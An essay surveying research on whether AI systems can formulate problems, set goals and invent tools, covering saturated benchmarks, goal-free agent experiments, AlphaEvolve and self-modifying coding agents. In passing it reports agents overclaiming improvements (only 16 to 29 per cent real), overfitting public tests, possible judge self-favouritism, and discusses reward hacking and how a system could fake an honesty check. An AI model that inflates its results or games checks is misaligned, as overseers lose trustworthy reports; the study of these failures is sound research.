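Mathematics gives an example of AI systems answering nearly all the questions that people have prepared for them. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems, and Epoch has declared its hardest part, Tier 4, saturated. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved before.

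*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that the people who wrote FrontierMath already knew the answers. This makes grading easy, but it also means that before any model saw a problem, an expert had chosen it, judged it worth setting and established that it had an answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score without doing any of these things itself.

Harder tests of this kind soon reach a limit, because a problem has a known answer only if people, or people with AI, have already solved it. Researchers have therefore begun to build tests from unanswered questions.

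### Tests built from unsolved questions

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. They range from Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, about sums of two primes, to a question first posted in 2025. The researchers found candidates with a system that extracts information from scientific papers, then searched the literature for solutions. They favoured problems whose solutions would be relatively easy to check.

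Seven models each submitted one attempt at every problem, with up to 12 hours of work and no internet access. Since there were no answers to compare with, four AI models each judged whether a submission solved the problem, made partial progress or achieved nothing new. GPT-6 Astra solved 14.02 per cent of the problems on average, and the other six solved between 2.44 and 7.01 per cent.

The four judges credited Astra with 15, 13, nine and nine solutions. The highest count came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which, like Astra, is an OpenAI model. It gave both OpenAI models their highest marks from any judge and every other model its lowest. It may have favoured OpenAI's models, or it may have been a better judge. All four judges ranked Astra first, so its lead is more certain than its exact percentage.

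One of Astra's successes concerned Pauling's estimate of the disorder that remains in a network. The question was whether the estimate's error disappears as each point gains more connections, however large the network is. Another model proved this only when the network's size was tied to the number of connections. Astra found a bound that didn't depend on size, and all four judges accepted its solution. On a problem about knots, Astra showed that the requested formula could not hold, while two other models kept calculating examples.

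Simon considered finding the right way to look at a problem part of ingenuity, and Astra was better at it than its rivals. But the knot problem explicitly allowed a refutation, and every model received the background, the progress so far and an account of the problem's scientific significance. A system formulating the problem itself would have to work out why an answer would matter.

OpenFrontiers has stricter grading. Yao and colleagues assembled 200 mathematical problems from public lists, papers and announcements. The lists include the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection in group theory, and a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Of these problems, 110 were open at the start of 2026 but had since been solved, and 90 were still open. Each has a formal statement in Lean, and a solution counts only if two independent programs accept the proof. AI agents helped to specify the tasks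 by reviewing whether each formal statement matched the original question.

The researchers gave seven agents 40 of the solved problems and ten of the open ones, with three hours for each attempt. Without access to outside information, each agent solved between zero and seven of the 40 and none of the ten open problems. With access to the live web, they solved up to 27 of the 40, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts across all runs, they had looked up a published solution.

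These low scores are weak evidence about the limits of AI. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. The seven agents did not include GPT-6 Astra, and some of them gave up early. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two OpenAI models typically stopped within about four minutes. When the researchers kept telling the agents how much time was left, GPT-6.1 Sol's total rose from two to seven and Sonnet's from none to four.

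Both tests go beyond FrontierMath because their problems, at least those still open, have no known answer that anyone could have given the models. But they still measure whether a system can solve problems chosen for it, so a system could solve all 282 without proposing a question of its own. The selection also favours questions with a clear success criterion, although many research questions, like Simon's about the Milwaukee playgrounds, begin without one.

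### How much a full score should change one's mind

A score is weaker evidence of an ability the more often systems without that ability would get the same score. Suppose someone gives a system a 50 per cent chance of being able to formulate worthwhile problems. If 95 per cent of systems with that ability would saturate a given test, and 80 per cent of systems without it would too, a full score should raise that person's estimate only to 54 per cent. These figures are invented, but when people have set every question in advance, there is little reason to expect the two groups to score very differently.

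A saturated benchmark is some evidence, though weak, that a system can formulate its own problems. If Simon was right that formulation depends on knowledge and on moving back and forth between posing problems and solving them, then a system that solves nearly everything it is given has much of what formulation requires. High scores don't show that a system can only follow instructions.

People who relied on the next test to show what AI couldn't do have been proved wrong too. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected that systems able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people. Astra disproved this in less than six months. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues had cited planning as something language models did poorly, and it is one of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

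The foundation also argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and an exact measure of correctness. Astra's results weaken the claim about knowledge, because the private games were meant to be unlike anything public. Practice on many similar games could still explain part of its success, and ARC Prize's analysis doesn't rule this out. The results don't test whether models need an exact measure of correctness, because every level gives an exact signal when the player wins.

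In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the ARC result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The evidence from these tests is consistent with that expectation, since they contain few such tasks. Given how earlier expectations turned out, it is safer to treat this one as a forecast about current systems than as a fixed limit.

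ARC Prize has described open-ended innovation and discovery as something only humans can do. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will concern what it calls the invention gap, according to Faisal. Tasks that require new ideas would be harder to prepare for through dense practice. But if the designers decide in advance what each idea has to achieve, they will be testing whether a system can invent something for a given purpose.

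A direct test of problem formulation would have to let the system come up with the question. Researchers could give each system a field and its literature, ask it to propose questions and give its reasons, and mix these with questions from people before experts judged them. The experts might disagree even more than the four judges of Astra's proofs did, and the value of some of the best questions might not be clear for years.

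## What AI agents do when given no task

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have preset goals, so an agent can only discover them. Goal setting is easier to observe when researchers put an agent in an environment with things to do, give it no task and record what it does. They still have to write a prompt, build a harness and choose what the environment contains, and any of these can suggest a goal.

### Agents built to choose their own goals

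Before language models were capable enough to try setting their own goals, researchers had already designed agents to do so. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An autotelic agent generates goals, selects one and rewards itself for progress towards it.

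Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description, such as a position in a maze or the phrase "find a red object", and R is a function that measures progress towards the goal. Because R works as a success criterion, an agent that generates both parts supplies its own criterion for each goal.

Researchers call a reward intrinsic if it comes from the agent's own learning or achievements rather than from an outside score. Some intrinsic rewards are for surprise or novelty, which an agent can seek without having a specific goal. Others are for reaching goals the agent has set itself.

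An agent with many possible goals also needs a way to choose among them. One common measure is learning progress:

LP(g) = |C₂(g) − C₁(g)|

Here C₁ is the agent's success rate on goal g over an earlier set of attempts, and C₂ is its success rate over the latest set. Suppose a robot can practise making a coin land heads or stacking two blocks. Its success rate has stayed at 50 per cent with the coin and risen from 10 to 30 per cent with the blocks. Learning progress is 0 for the coin and 0.2 for the blocks, so the robot practises stacking. R-Zero's formula, which gives the highest reward at 50 per cent, would have given the coin a reward of 1 and the blocks 0.6. Because learning progress ignores the direction of the change, the robot also returns to skills it is losing.

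Forestier's *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* describes agents that received no target goal but found skills that led to harder ones, such as using one tool to control another.

Exploring without a task can also prepare an agent for later tasks. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Each agent explored and built a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The researchers then tested how well that model supported particular tasks. Many agents controlling simulated bodies did as well as agents trained on the tasks themselves. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best agent reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agents' performance. Rewards for surprise and uncertainty did best overall.

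In all these systems, a designer chose the intrinsic reward. Rewarding learning progress can direct a robot to goals it can learn, but like the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, it does not measure whether those goals are useful.

### Goals that a language model proposes

Language models offered another source of goals, because their training text describes many things that people have found worth doing. An early example was Voyager (2023), an agent for the video game Minecraft. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Voyager followed a prompted curriculum and stored programs that had passed a check as skills for later use. The prompt set the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and the language model chose the next step based on what the agent had and where it was. Voyager therefore set its own tasks in a limited sense, but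 the reason for pursuing them came from the prompt.

OMNI-EPIC (2024) gave the language model more freedom. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, the system started with a few tasks, such as kicking a ball through posts, and wrote new ones as computer code. A second language model then judged whether each task was interesting, meaning novel, creative, fun, useful and neither too easy nor too hard. The team stopped the system because of the computing cost, after it had invented more than 200 tasks, including clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* combines the two approaches. A language model writes goals as reward code, and the agent practises the ones it is making progress on.

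*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) came closer to testing an agent without a task. According to Cloos and colleagues, its agent kept notes in files and proposed its own tasks, but the researchers had built in a task-generation stage and assessed the results only qualitatively. Requiring an agent to propose a task can show what it would choose, but not whether it would have chosen anything without being asked.

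### Thirteen agents on an island

In the main experiment by Cloos and colleagues, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours controlling a body on a simulated island, with no task and no score. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received the name, position and shape of every object as text and could use six commands, including jump, pick up and throw. Every hour, the software running the agents cleared the conversation and reset the island, but the agents kept their notes and programs.

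The agents built towers, climbed, laid out patterns, made up sports and ran experiments. Eight of them reached the Spire, the island's highest point. One never got onto a platform. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it checked its notes for shapes it had already made, then arranged the cubes into a figure, such as a butterfly or a sailboat. Another celebrated a 50-cycle juggling record, then noticed that the catches had been too quick to be genuine, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

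The agents also learned from this activity. The researchers later gave them, and 13 others with empty notes, four one-hour tasks. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new agents, though the two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. The knowledge was in the notes, and when the researchers deleted every mention of one agent's discovery that throwing the rock hard produced extra cubes, that agent built an average of two towers instead of six. Some notes were wrong and did harm. For example, the agent that never climbed had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for it.

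The goals were varied, and some lasted for many hours, but the researchers had helped to sustain them. When the model stopped and waited for a message, as it often did, the harness sent one: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers added hourly resets because agents left in one long session became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops.

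The prompt also described the agent as curious and easily bored. The researchers ran five more agents without this persona, on a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that the persona was not the main source of the goals. But these five agents had the same island and the same note templates. The templates suggested labelling hypotheses and recording what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged experiments. Names such as "Spire" and "Peak" may have encouraged climbing.

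The model made a larger difference. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full persona but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern.

The agents often gave reasons for what they did, but most were brief. One spelled its name in cubes because it wanted to do "something more personal". It gave a better reason for repeating a throw several times after it saw that a thrown rock had produced cubes, noting that an unlimited supply of blocks would change what it could build. This comes close to problem formulation, since the agent had identified a narrow question and explained why the answer mattered, if only for its own building.

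The researchers had planted that effect for the agents to find. Six agents also discovered an effect the researchers had not planned. A block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground, because of a rule a coding model added while writing the island's program. One agent reasoned that the block takes on the thrower's speed, so a throw made while falling should not go as high. It tested this, and the block peaked at 8.07 units, compared with 8.77 for a throw from the ground. Nobody had asked the agent to investigate this, and the people who built the island did not know what it would find.

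### Agents among office files

Agents did much less in a setting that resembled a workplace. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to the files of four fictional public services, including city budgeting and hospital ward staffing. The files contained matters that needed attention, including pending reviews, gaps in the records and unfair allocations that an agent could find only by comparing files. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. Only the agent could change anything during a run, so no outside event could prompt it to act.

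Three of the prompts left everything open, for example "Do what you want." A fourth asked for a short summary of the files. In later runs, a fifth prompt pointed to the files without naming a task.

| Prompt | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced a file or a task of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Three open prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
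| Write a short summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The second row leaves out one model that the researchers had to replace. Even the figure of 18.7 per cent overstates what the agents achieved, because Apertus-8B, a small open model, accounted for almost half of the productive runs, and most of the files it wrote were boilerplate. Only 9.3 per cent of the open runs ended with a file that contained checkable content and no errors.

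Some of this inactivity may have been appropriate. In 32.4 per cent of the open runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Staff may also not want an agent to rewrite a hospital's plans unasked. The researchers' university used the test to choose an admissions assistant and picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records. But in about half of the open runs, the agent wrote nothing and didn't say that it needed an instruction, so it is at best a guess that the agent was showing restraint.

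The contrast with the island has several possible causes: most of the ten models in the office experiment were small or old, the island had an automatic message urging the agents on, and toys are easier to play with than a budget. The one newer model in the office experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was far more active. Given the prompt that pointed to the files, it worked on at least one of the matters needing attention in 87 per cent of its runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote something that contradicted the records. The low average is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current models would do.

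Agents also read information without reacting to it when they have a task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks and found that agents struggled to react to unexpected information. An agent that overlooks a complete solution to its own task is likely to overlook an unresolved review that nobody has mentioned.

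Training may be able to change this. In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained agents to study an unfamiliar environment before receiving any task. During training, the reward depended on how much the agents' notes improved their success on later tasks. After training, the agents were meant to explore spontaneously, without a reward. They then choose what to study, although people chose the purpose.

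The company Induction Labs tested whether the experience a model chooses for itself makes good training data. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model explored a computer terminal and reached up to five times as many different states. A model trained on this experience outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out benchmark. This is evidence that the experience was useful, but a model can collect useful experience without having a reason to seek it.

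### Scoring the record of an inquiry

Tian and Narayanan's scale requires researchers to judge whether an agent had a reason before it acted or added one afterwards, which they can do by looking at the agent's log.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns such logs into scores. A language model extracts the agent's beliefs, predictions and questions, each with an exact quotation, and a program checks that the quotation appears at the cited step of the log. The agent therefore can't claim afterwards that it expected a surprising result. The method then links each statement to the actions that tested it, and only the result of an action can support or refute a statement.

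Most of the scores are the share of opportunities that the agent took. In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the status of a claim the agent had made, and 30 of 62 experiments produced a result that the agent read and judged. The run's score for experiments is the average of these two shares, 0.52. Other scores measure whether the agent bases its beliefs on evidence, repairs or explains ideas that fail, and avoids reward hacking.

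Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 runs on 12 tasks in areas such as chip design and the training of language models. Agents claimed many improvements, but only 16 to 29 per cent of them were real. The researchers also measured agents' habits, such as whether an agent refines one idea or keeps trying new ones. The choice of model explained a median of 43 per cent of the variation in these habits, and the task only 7 per cent. Kozachek and Srivastava likewise found larger differences between models than between prompts.

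People had set all 12 tasks, so the benchmark measures how an agent conducts an inquiry, not whether it can choose one. Researchers could apply the same method to the island. The prediction about throwing while falling should earn credit, but one agent's belief that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape should not, since the island has no aerodynamics. The method would be little help in judging an agent's decision to spell its name, because no experiment on the island could show whether that was worth doing.

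### The objection that the agents are imitating people

Bowling, constellations and one agent's heart-shaped memorial to a lost ring all come from human culture. The main prompt also called the agent "a being living in your world". A sceptic can argue that the model has no goals and is merely continuing a familiar kind of story about a castaway who explores an island and finds ways to pass the time. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, raised a related objection to OMNI-EPIC in Science News. He thought its language models were less inventive because they had learned from human data and no longer changed.

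Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents gained knowledge there that improved their later results. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were only reciting, but it doesn't settle where their goals came from, since an agent imitating an explorer could also learn about a new island.

A better reply is that people learn their goals from others too. A child who builds a sandcastle has usually seen one, and Simon's first research topic came from a professor's project. If a borrowed goal could not be a person's own, people would have very few goals of their own. Where a goal came from matters less than whether it guides action over time, survives setbacks, changes in response to discoveries and leads to further goals that nobody supplied. The juggling agent held itself to a stricter standard even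 though this meant giving up its own record, and the discovery about the rock made new building projects possible. Both count to some extent towards calling a goal the agent's own, even if the idea of juggling came from people.

The comparison with people is limited because hunger, money, boredom and other people's reactions lead people to drop some of the goals they pick up. On the island, no goal had any consequence beyond the agent's notes, and the cubes were back in place within the hour. The experiment shows that some agents can find things to do and keep at them with a little prompting, but not whether they would choose well, because nothing on the island made one choice better than another.

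## Making and inventing tools

The agents on the island saved programs they had written and reused them in later sessions, much as Voyager built its library of skills. These programs are tools, but an instrument, program or method counts as an invented tool only if nobody supplied it and it makes new tasks feasible. A new mathematical method or definition can also be a tool, though nearly all the experiments concern programs.

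### Four grades of tool ability

Researchers use the term "tool creation" for both a short sorting function and a program that finds new mathematics. Dividing tool creation into four grades helps distinguish such cases.

| Grade | In the bus case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Using a supplied tool | Run the operator's timetable program | The system picks the right tool and gives it correct inputs |
| Combining supplied tools | Pass the timetable to a map program to estimate walking times | No single tool is enough, and nobody has given the order of steps |
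| Making a tool for a stated need | When asked, write a program that counts people left at stops | The tool works on cases its maker has not seen |
| Inventing a tool | Build the counter unasked, so that the operator learns that people are being left behind | With the tool, people can recognise a need or do a kind of task that was out of reach before |

The counter appears in both of the last two rows, and its code could be the same in each, so graders can't rely on the finished tool alone. They also need to know who asked for it.

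Unseen cases matter because a program can pass a test by storing the answers to its examples. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against this by having models write tools from easy examples and then testing the tools on harder ones. The tests include ten kinds of task absent from training.

### One model makes the tool and another uses it

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between an expensive model, GPT-4, and a cheaper one, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

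1. GPT-4 sees three solved examples of a task and writes a general function for solving such tasks. If the function crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
2. GPT-4 turns three more solved examples into tests and runs the function on them.
3. It packages the function with examples of how to turn a question into a call to the function.
4. GPT-3.5 reads the package and writes a call for each new question. The computer runs the function and returns the answer.

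One task was to work out the order of five objects from clues. GPT-4 wrote a function that goes through all 120 orders and picks the one that fits the clues. With this function, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66.4 to 79.7 per cent. On a task of finding a meeting time that suits everyone, its accuracy rose from 18.9 to 100 per cent.

The division of labour also saves money, because a GPT-4 call cost at least 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call at the time. Suppose that making a tool takes ten GPT-4 calls and that there are 240 questions to answer, with one call each. If a GPT-3.5 call costs one unit, answering them all with GPT-4 would cost 240 × 15 = 3,600 units, while making the tool with GPT-4 and using it with GPT-3.5 would cost 10 × 15 + 240 = 390.

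These tools belong to the third grade. People chose the tasks and supplied the solved examples, and the functions were textbook methods such as sorting a list or finding where time intervals overlap. Making them still took some skill. GPT-3.5 failed in all five attempts to write the function for the ordering task, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples.

Cai and colleagues also used a model to check whether each incoming question needed a new tool, and it was right about 96 per cent of the time. It could therefore detect a missing tool, but only after somebody had sent a question that required one.

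*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that leaves out the solved examples and gives models only a description of what a set of tools should accomplish. The model must decide which tools to include and what inputs each should take, and then write them all. A smaller model then attempts tasks with the new tools, and its success is scored relative to its success with the original ones. The benchmark covers 86 sets, with 508 tools in total.

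GPT-5.1 scored 0.372 when it had to write everything in one pass and 0.604 when it could run and repair its code for up to ten steps. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.103 to 0.581. Only 14 per cent of its tool sets ran in one pass, compared with 98 per cent after repairs. Many of its one-pass failures were therefore faults that it could fix after running the code.

Both models date from 2025. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether newer models can build entire agents when people describe what each agent is for, such as answering managers' questions about customers and sales. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.1 per cent, and the weakest models scored 0.

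### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, improve programs over many generations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure.

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with others that may offer useful ideas.
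3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes changes to the first one.
4. The evaluator scores the changed program, which then enters the database and may become the starting point for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones. FunSearch worked in much the same way but changed only a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals.

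AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote the evaluator for this problem. It ran each candidate search program from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it reached them. The first candidate was a standard optimisation method. AlphaEvolve made 15 changes to it, including adding a penalty for values far from whole or half numbers and random noise to help the search explore. AlphaEvolve thus improved the tool, a search program, that found the new procedure.

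In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) questioned the value of this result. He pointed out that the procedure uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Since one complex multiplication takes three real ones, the total for real matrices would be between 50 and 144 real multiplications. He also asked how many settings people had tried and how much time they had spent getting the results.

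Later research suggests that people can do a large share of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Their first statement of a problem was often incomplete, and they worked out the missing requirements as results came back.

AlphaEvolve has now proved useful in science outside mathematics, which Davis saw little reason to expect. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system designed quantum computing circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. These made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on the company's Willow processor. The circuits come close to the fourth grade because they let that machine do a new kind of task, but they fall short because people had already decided that they wanted such simulations.

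### An agent that rewrites its own harness

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. Its system starts with a coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

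In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its harness, leaving the underlying model's weights unchanged. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had built an editor that could show selected lines and replace specific text. They had also added a procedure that made several attempts at a task and used a second model to choose the best.

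The archive mattered because some useful changes lowered the score at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents. Progress was slower when the researchers kept only the latest working version, because one bad change made the next improvement harder.

The agents identified a specific need from their own failures, since nobody had told them that their editor was too crude. This goes a little beyond making a tool on request. But the need mattered only because it affected the benchmark score, and people had chosen both the benchmark and the rule for selecting parent agents. A tool that explained repairs clearly to users would not have raised the score unless it also helped the agent pass more tests.

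Newer systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its tools while working on a repair instead of between rounds of testing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that turns test results into suggestions for improvement, and agents could not alter it. The hyperagents in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite that procedure too. In the experiments, they gave themselves a lasting memory and a way of tracking which changes had worked, but the tasks and the scoring method stayed fixed.

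### Whether the tools work elsewhere

To check whether the tools suited only the benchmark they were developed on, the researchers tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot. It scored 28.9 per cent, almost as good as the 30.7 per cent of the agent that had evolved there. The benefit was much smaller in the other direction, where the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. The tools also improved results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used to make them. With that model, the original harness scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent.

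Hyperagents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were better at a more distant task, producing agents that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of this benefit came from the improvement procedure they had rewritten, not from the part that did the original tasks. The rewritten procedure was closer to a method for making tools than to a single tool.

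Other systems save written instructions, which researchers call skills, instead of rewriting a harness. *V-Gym* (2026) describes an agent that built a bank of skills by practising visual reasoning. The bank raised average scores on two benchmarks from other domains, from 39.6 to 46.2 on one and from 31.3 to 35.4 on the other.

Transferring skills between models can also hurt performance. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 comparisons in which one model used a skill that another had written. The skill raised the score by more than five points in 42 per cent of them but lowered it in 30 per cent. The strongest models didn't always write the most useful skills. On a test of household tasks, the skills written by Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, were the most useful on average.

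These results show that models can make tools that are useful beyond the tasks they practised on. They are weaker evidence about the fourth grade, because in every case people had already decided what would count as an improvement. Nearly all the papers surveyed by Chen and colleagues likewise studied improvement against a fixed outside evaluator. An agent in such an experiment has little opportunity to reveal a need, because a tool that did so would get no credit.

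### The claim that AI only recombines

An invention can be built from existing parts, so AI systems could invent things even if, as critics often say, they only recombine what people have already made. In one sense every new program is a recombination, because it consists of instructions that existed before, but this is as true of people's programs as of those AI systems write. It is also true of much else that people invent. Strassen's method uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, drew on earlier work on recurrent networks and attention, as the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine points out.

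Distinguishing invention from mere recombination requires a further condition. One candidate is that the new arrangement must make something feasible that known arrangements of the same parts did not. The gain must also come from the arrangement itself and hold up on cases not used to select it. Without these requirements, someone could adjust the numbers in a familiar program until its score rose and call the result an invention.

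*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) checked for both problems in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common change was adjusting numbers. Changes to a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about one and a half times as high. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

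The researchers then took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and used a standard optimisation method to adjust only their numbers, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's best score. Much of the later progress was therefore tuning. But the programs already contained the structure the run had developed by then, so the result doesn't show that structure was unimportant.

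Some gains also disappeared on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the programming problems they were tested on. In one case, the public score rose while the rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

The charge of recombination fits some tools better than others. GPT-4's sorting function and the Darwin Gödel Machine's line editor were new to the systems that used them, but programmers had long had both. The procedure with 48 multiplications is a real invention, though it reduces the work in an old task instead of making a new one possible. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but none that worked for real or complex numbers could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, as this one can. The search program that discovered it had new structure as well as new numbers, and anyone can check the procedure exactly. For two complex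 matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, applying it repeatedly takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

Many human inventions would not meet a stricter condition either. A new kind of corkscrew may be ingenious, but it does the same job as existing ones. The telescope clearly meets the condition. Spectacle makers already had the lenses, and putting two of them in a tube let Galileo see moons around Jupiter that nobody had known to look for.

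The first telescopes, however, met an ordinary need, seeing distant things such as ships. They became tools for discovering moons because somebody pointed one at the sky. A tool's grade can therefore rise after its maker has finished it, and AlphaEvolve's quantum circuits could still reach the fourth grade if the simulations they allow lead physicists to questions nobody had thought to ask.

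## Revising the criterion of success

A new tool, such as one that counts stranded bus passengers, can show that a success criterion is faulty, but somebody still has to replace the criterion. A system that replaces its own criterion may be correcting a mistake or just making its job easier.

### Better measures, new aims and reward hacking

Suppose a school library exists to get pupils reading, and the school judges it by the number of loans, which was 1,000 last term. Loans are a proxy, a measure that stands in for an aim, but they are a poor proxy because many books come back unopened. The librarian could improve the proxy without changing the aim by counting only the books that pupils finished, say 600. The librarian could also argue for changing the aim to teaching pupils to judge what they read online, because they now do most of their reading there. Or the librarian could lend every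 book for one week instead of four and count each renewal as a loan, which could raise the figure to 4,000 without anyone reading more.

Counting finished books and giving the library a new aim both revise the criterion of success. Counting renewals also changes how the library keeps score, but it is reward hacking. To tell revision from reward hacking, an observer can check whether the change comes with a reason, whether such changes ever lower the system's own score, and whether outsiders endorse them.

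The reason for changing a criterion has to refer to something other than the score. For example, anyone can check the claim that many borrowed books come back unread. As with the motives for a research question, a reason is better evidence if it comes before the change, and better still if it leads to a prediction that could fail.

A revision that lowers the system's own score is harder to explain as self-serving. Counting finished books lowers the librarian's score by 400 points, and an agent on the simulated island took a similar loss when it cancelled its own juggling record. A revision that raises the score can still be right, so the pattern over many revisions matters more than any single one. If honest revisions lowered the score half the time, ten in a row would all raise it by chance only once in 1,024 times. A system that knew about this check could pass it dishonestly by accepting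 a few small losses.

The outsiders should understand the purpose of the measure and gain nothing from the score. Their endorsement is most informative when everyone agrees on the aim and only the proxy is in dispute. If the aim changes, they may object because they valued the old one, and they may be entitled to, as a school is entitled to decide what its library is for.

### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed a thesis on AM, a program that explored mathematics with no particular problem to solve. According to *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979), it started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. The heuristics proposed tasks and attached reasons to them. AM rated each task by combining its reasons, then worked on the one with the highest rating.

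In one run, AM had rated multiplication as interesting and had defined the divisors of a number. Using a heuristic for examining extreme cases, it then looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were squares (49, for example, has the divisors 1, 7 and 49), and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM treated this as unlikely to be a coincidence and raised its interest ratings for the concepts involved. The person watching renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

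In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 new concepts, about half of which were well known in mathematics. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. The ratings were essential to this behaviour. When AM alternated between its highest-rated task and a random one, it took only twice as long, but it no longer looked like a rational researcher to a human observer.

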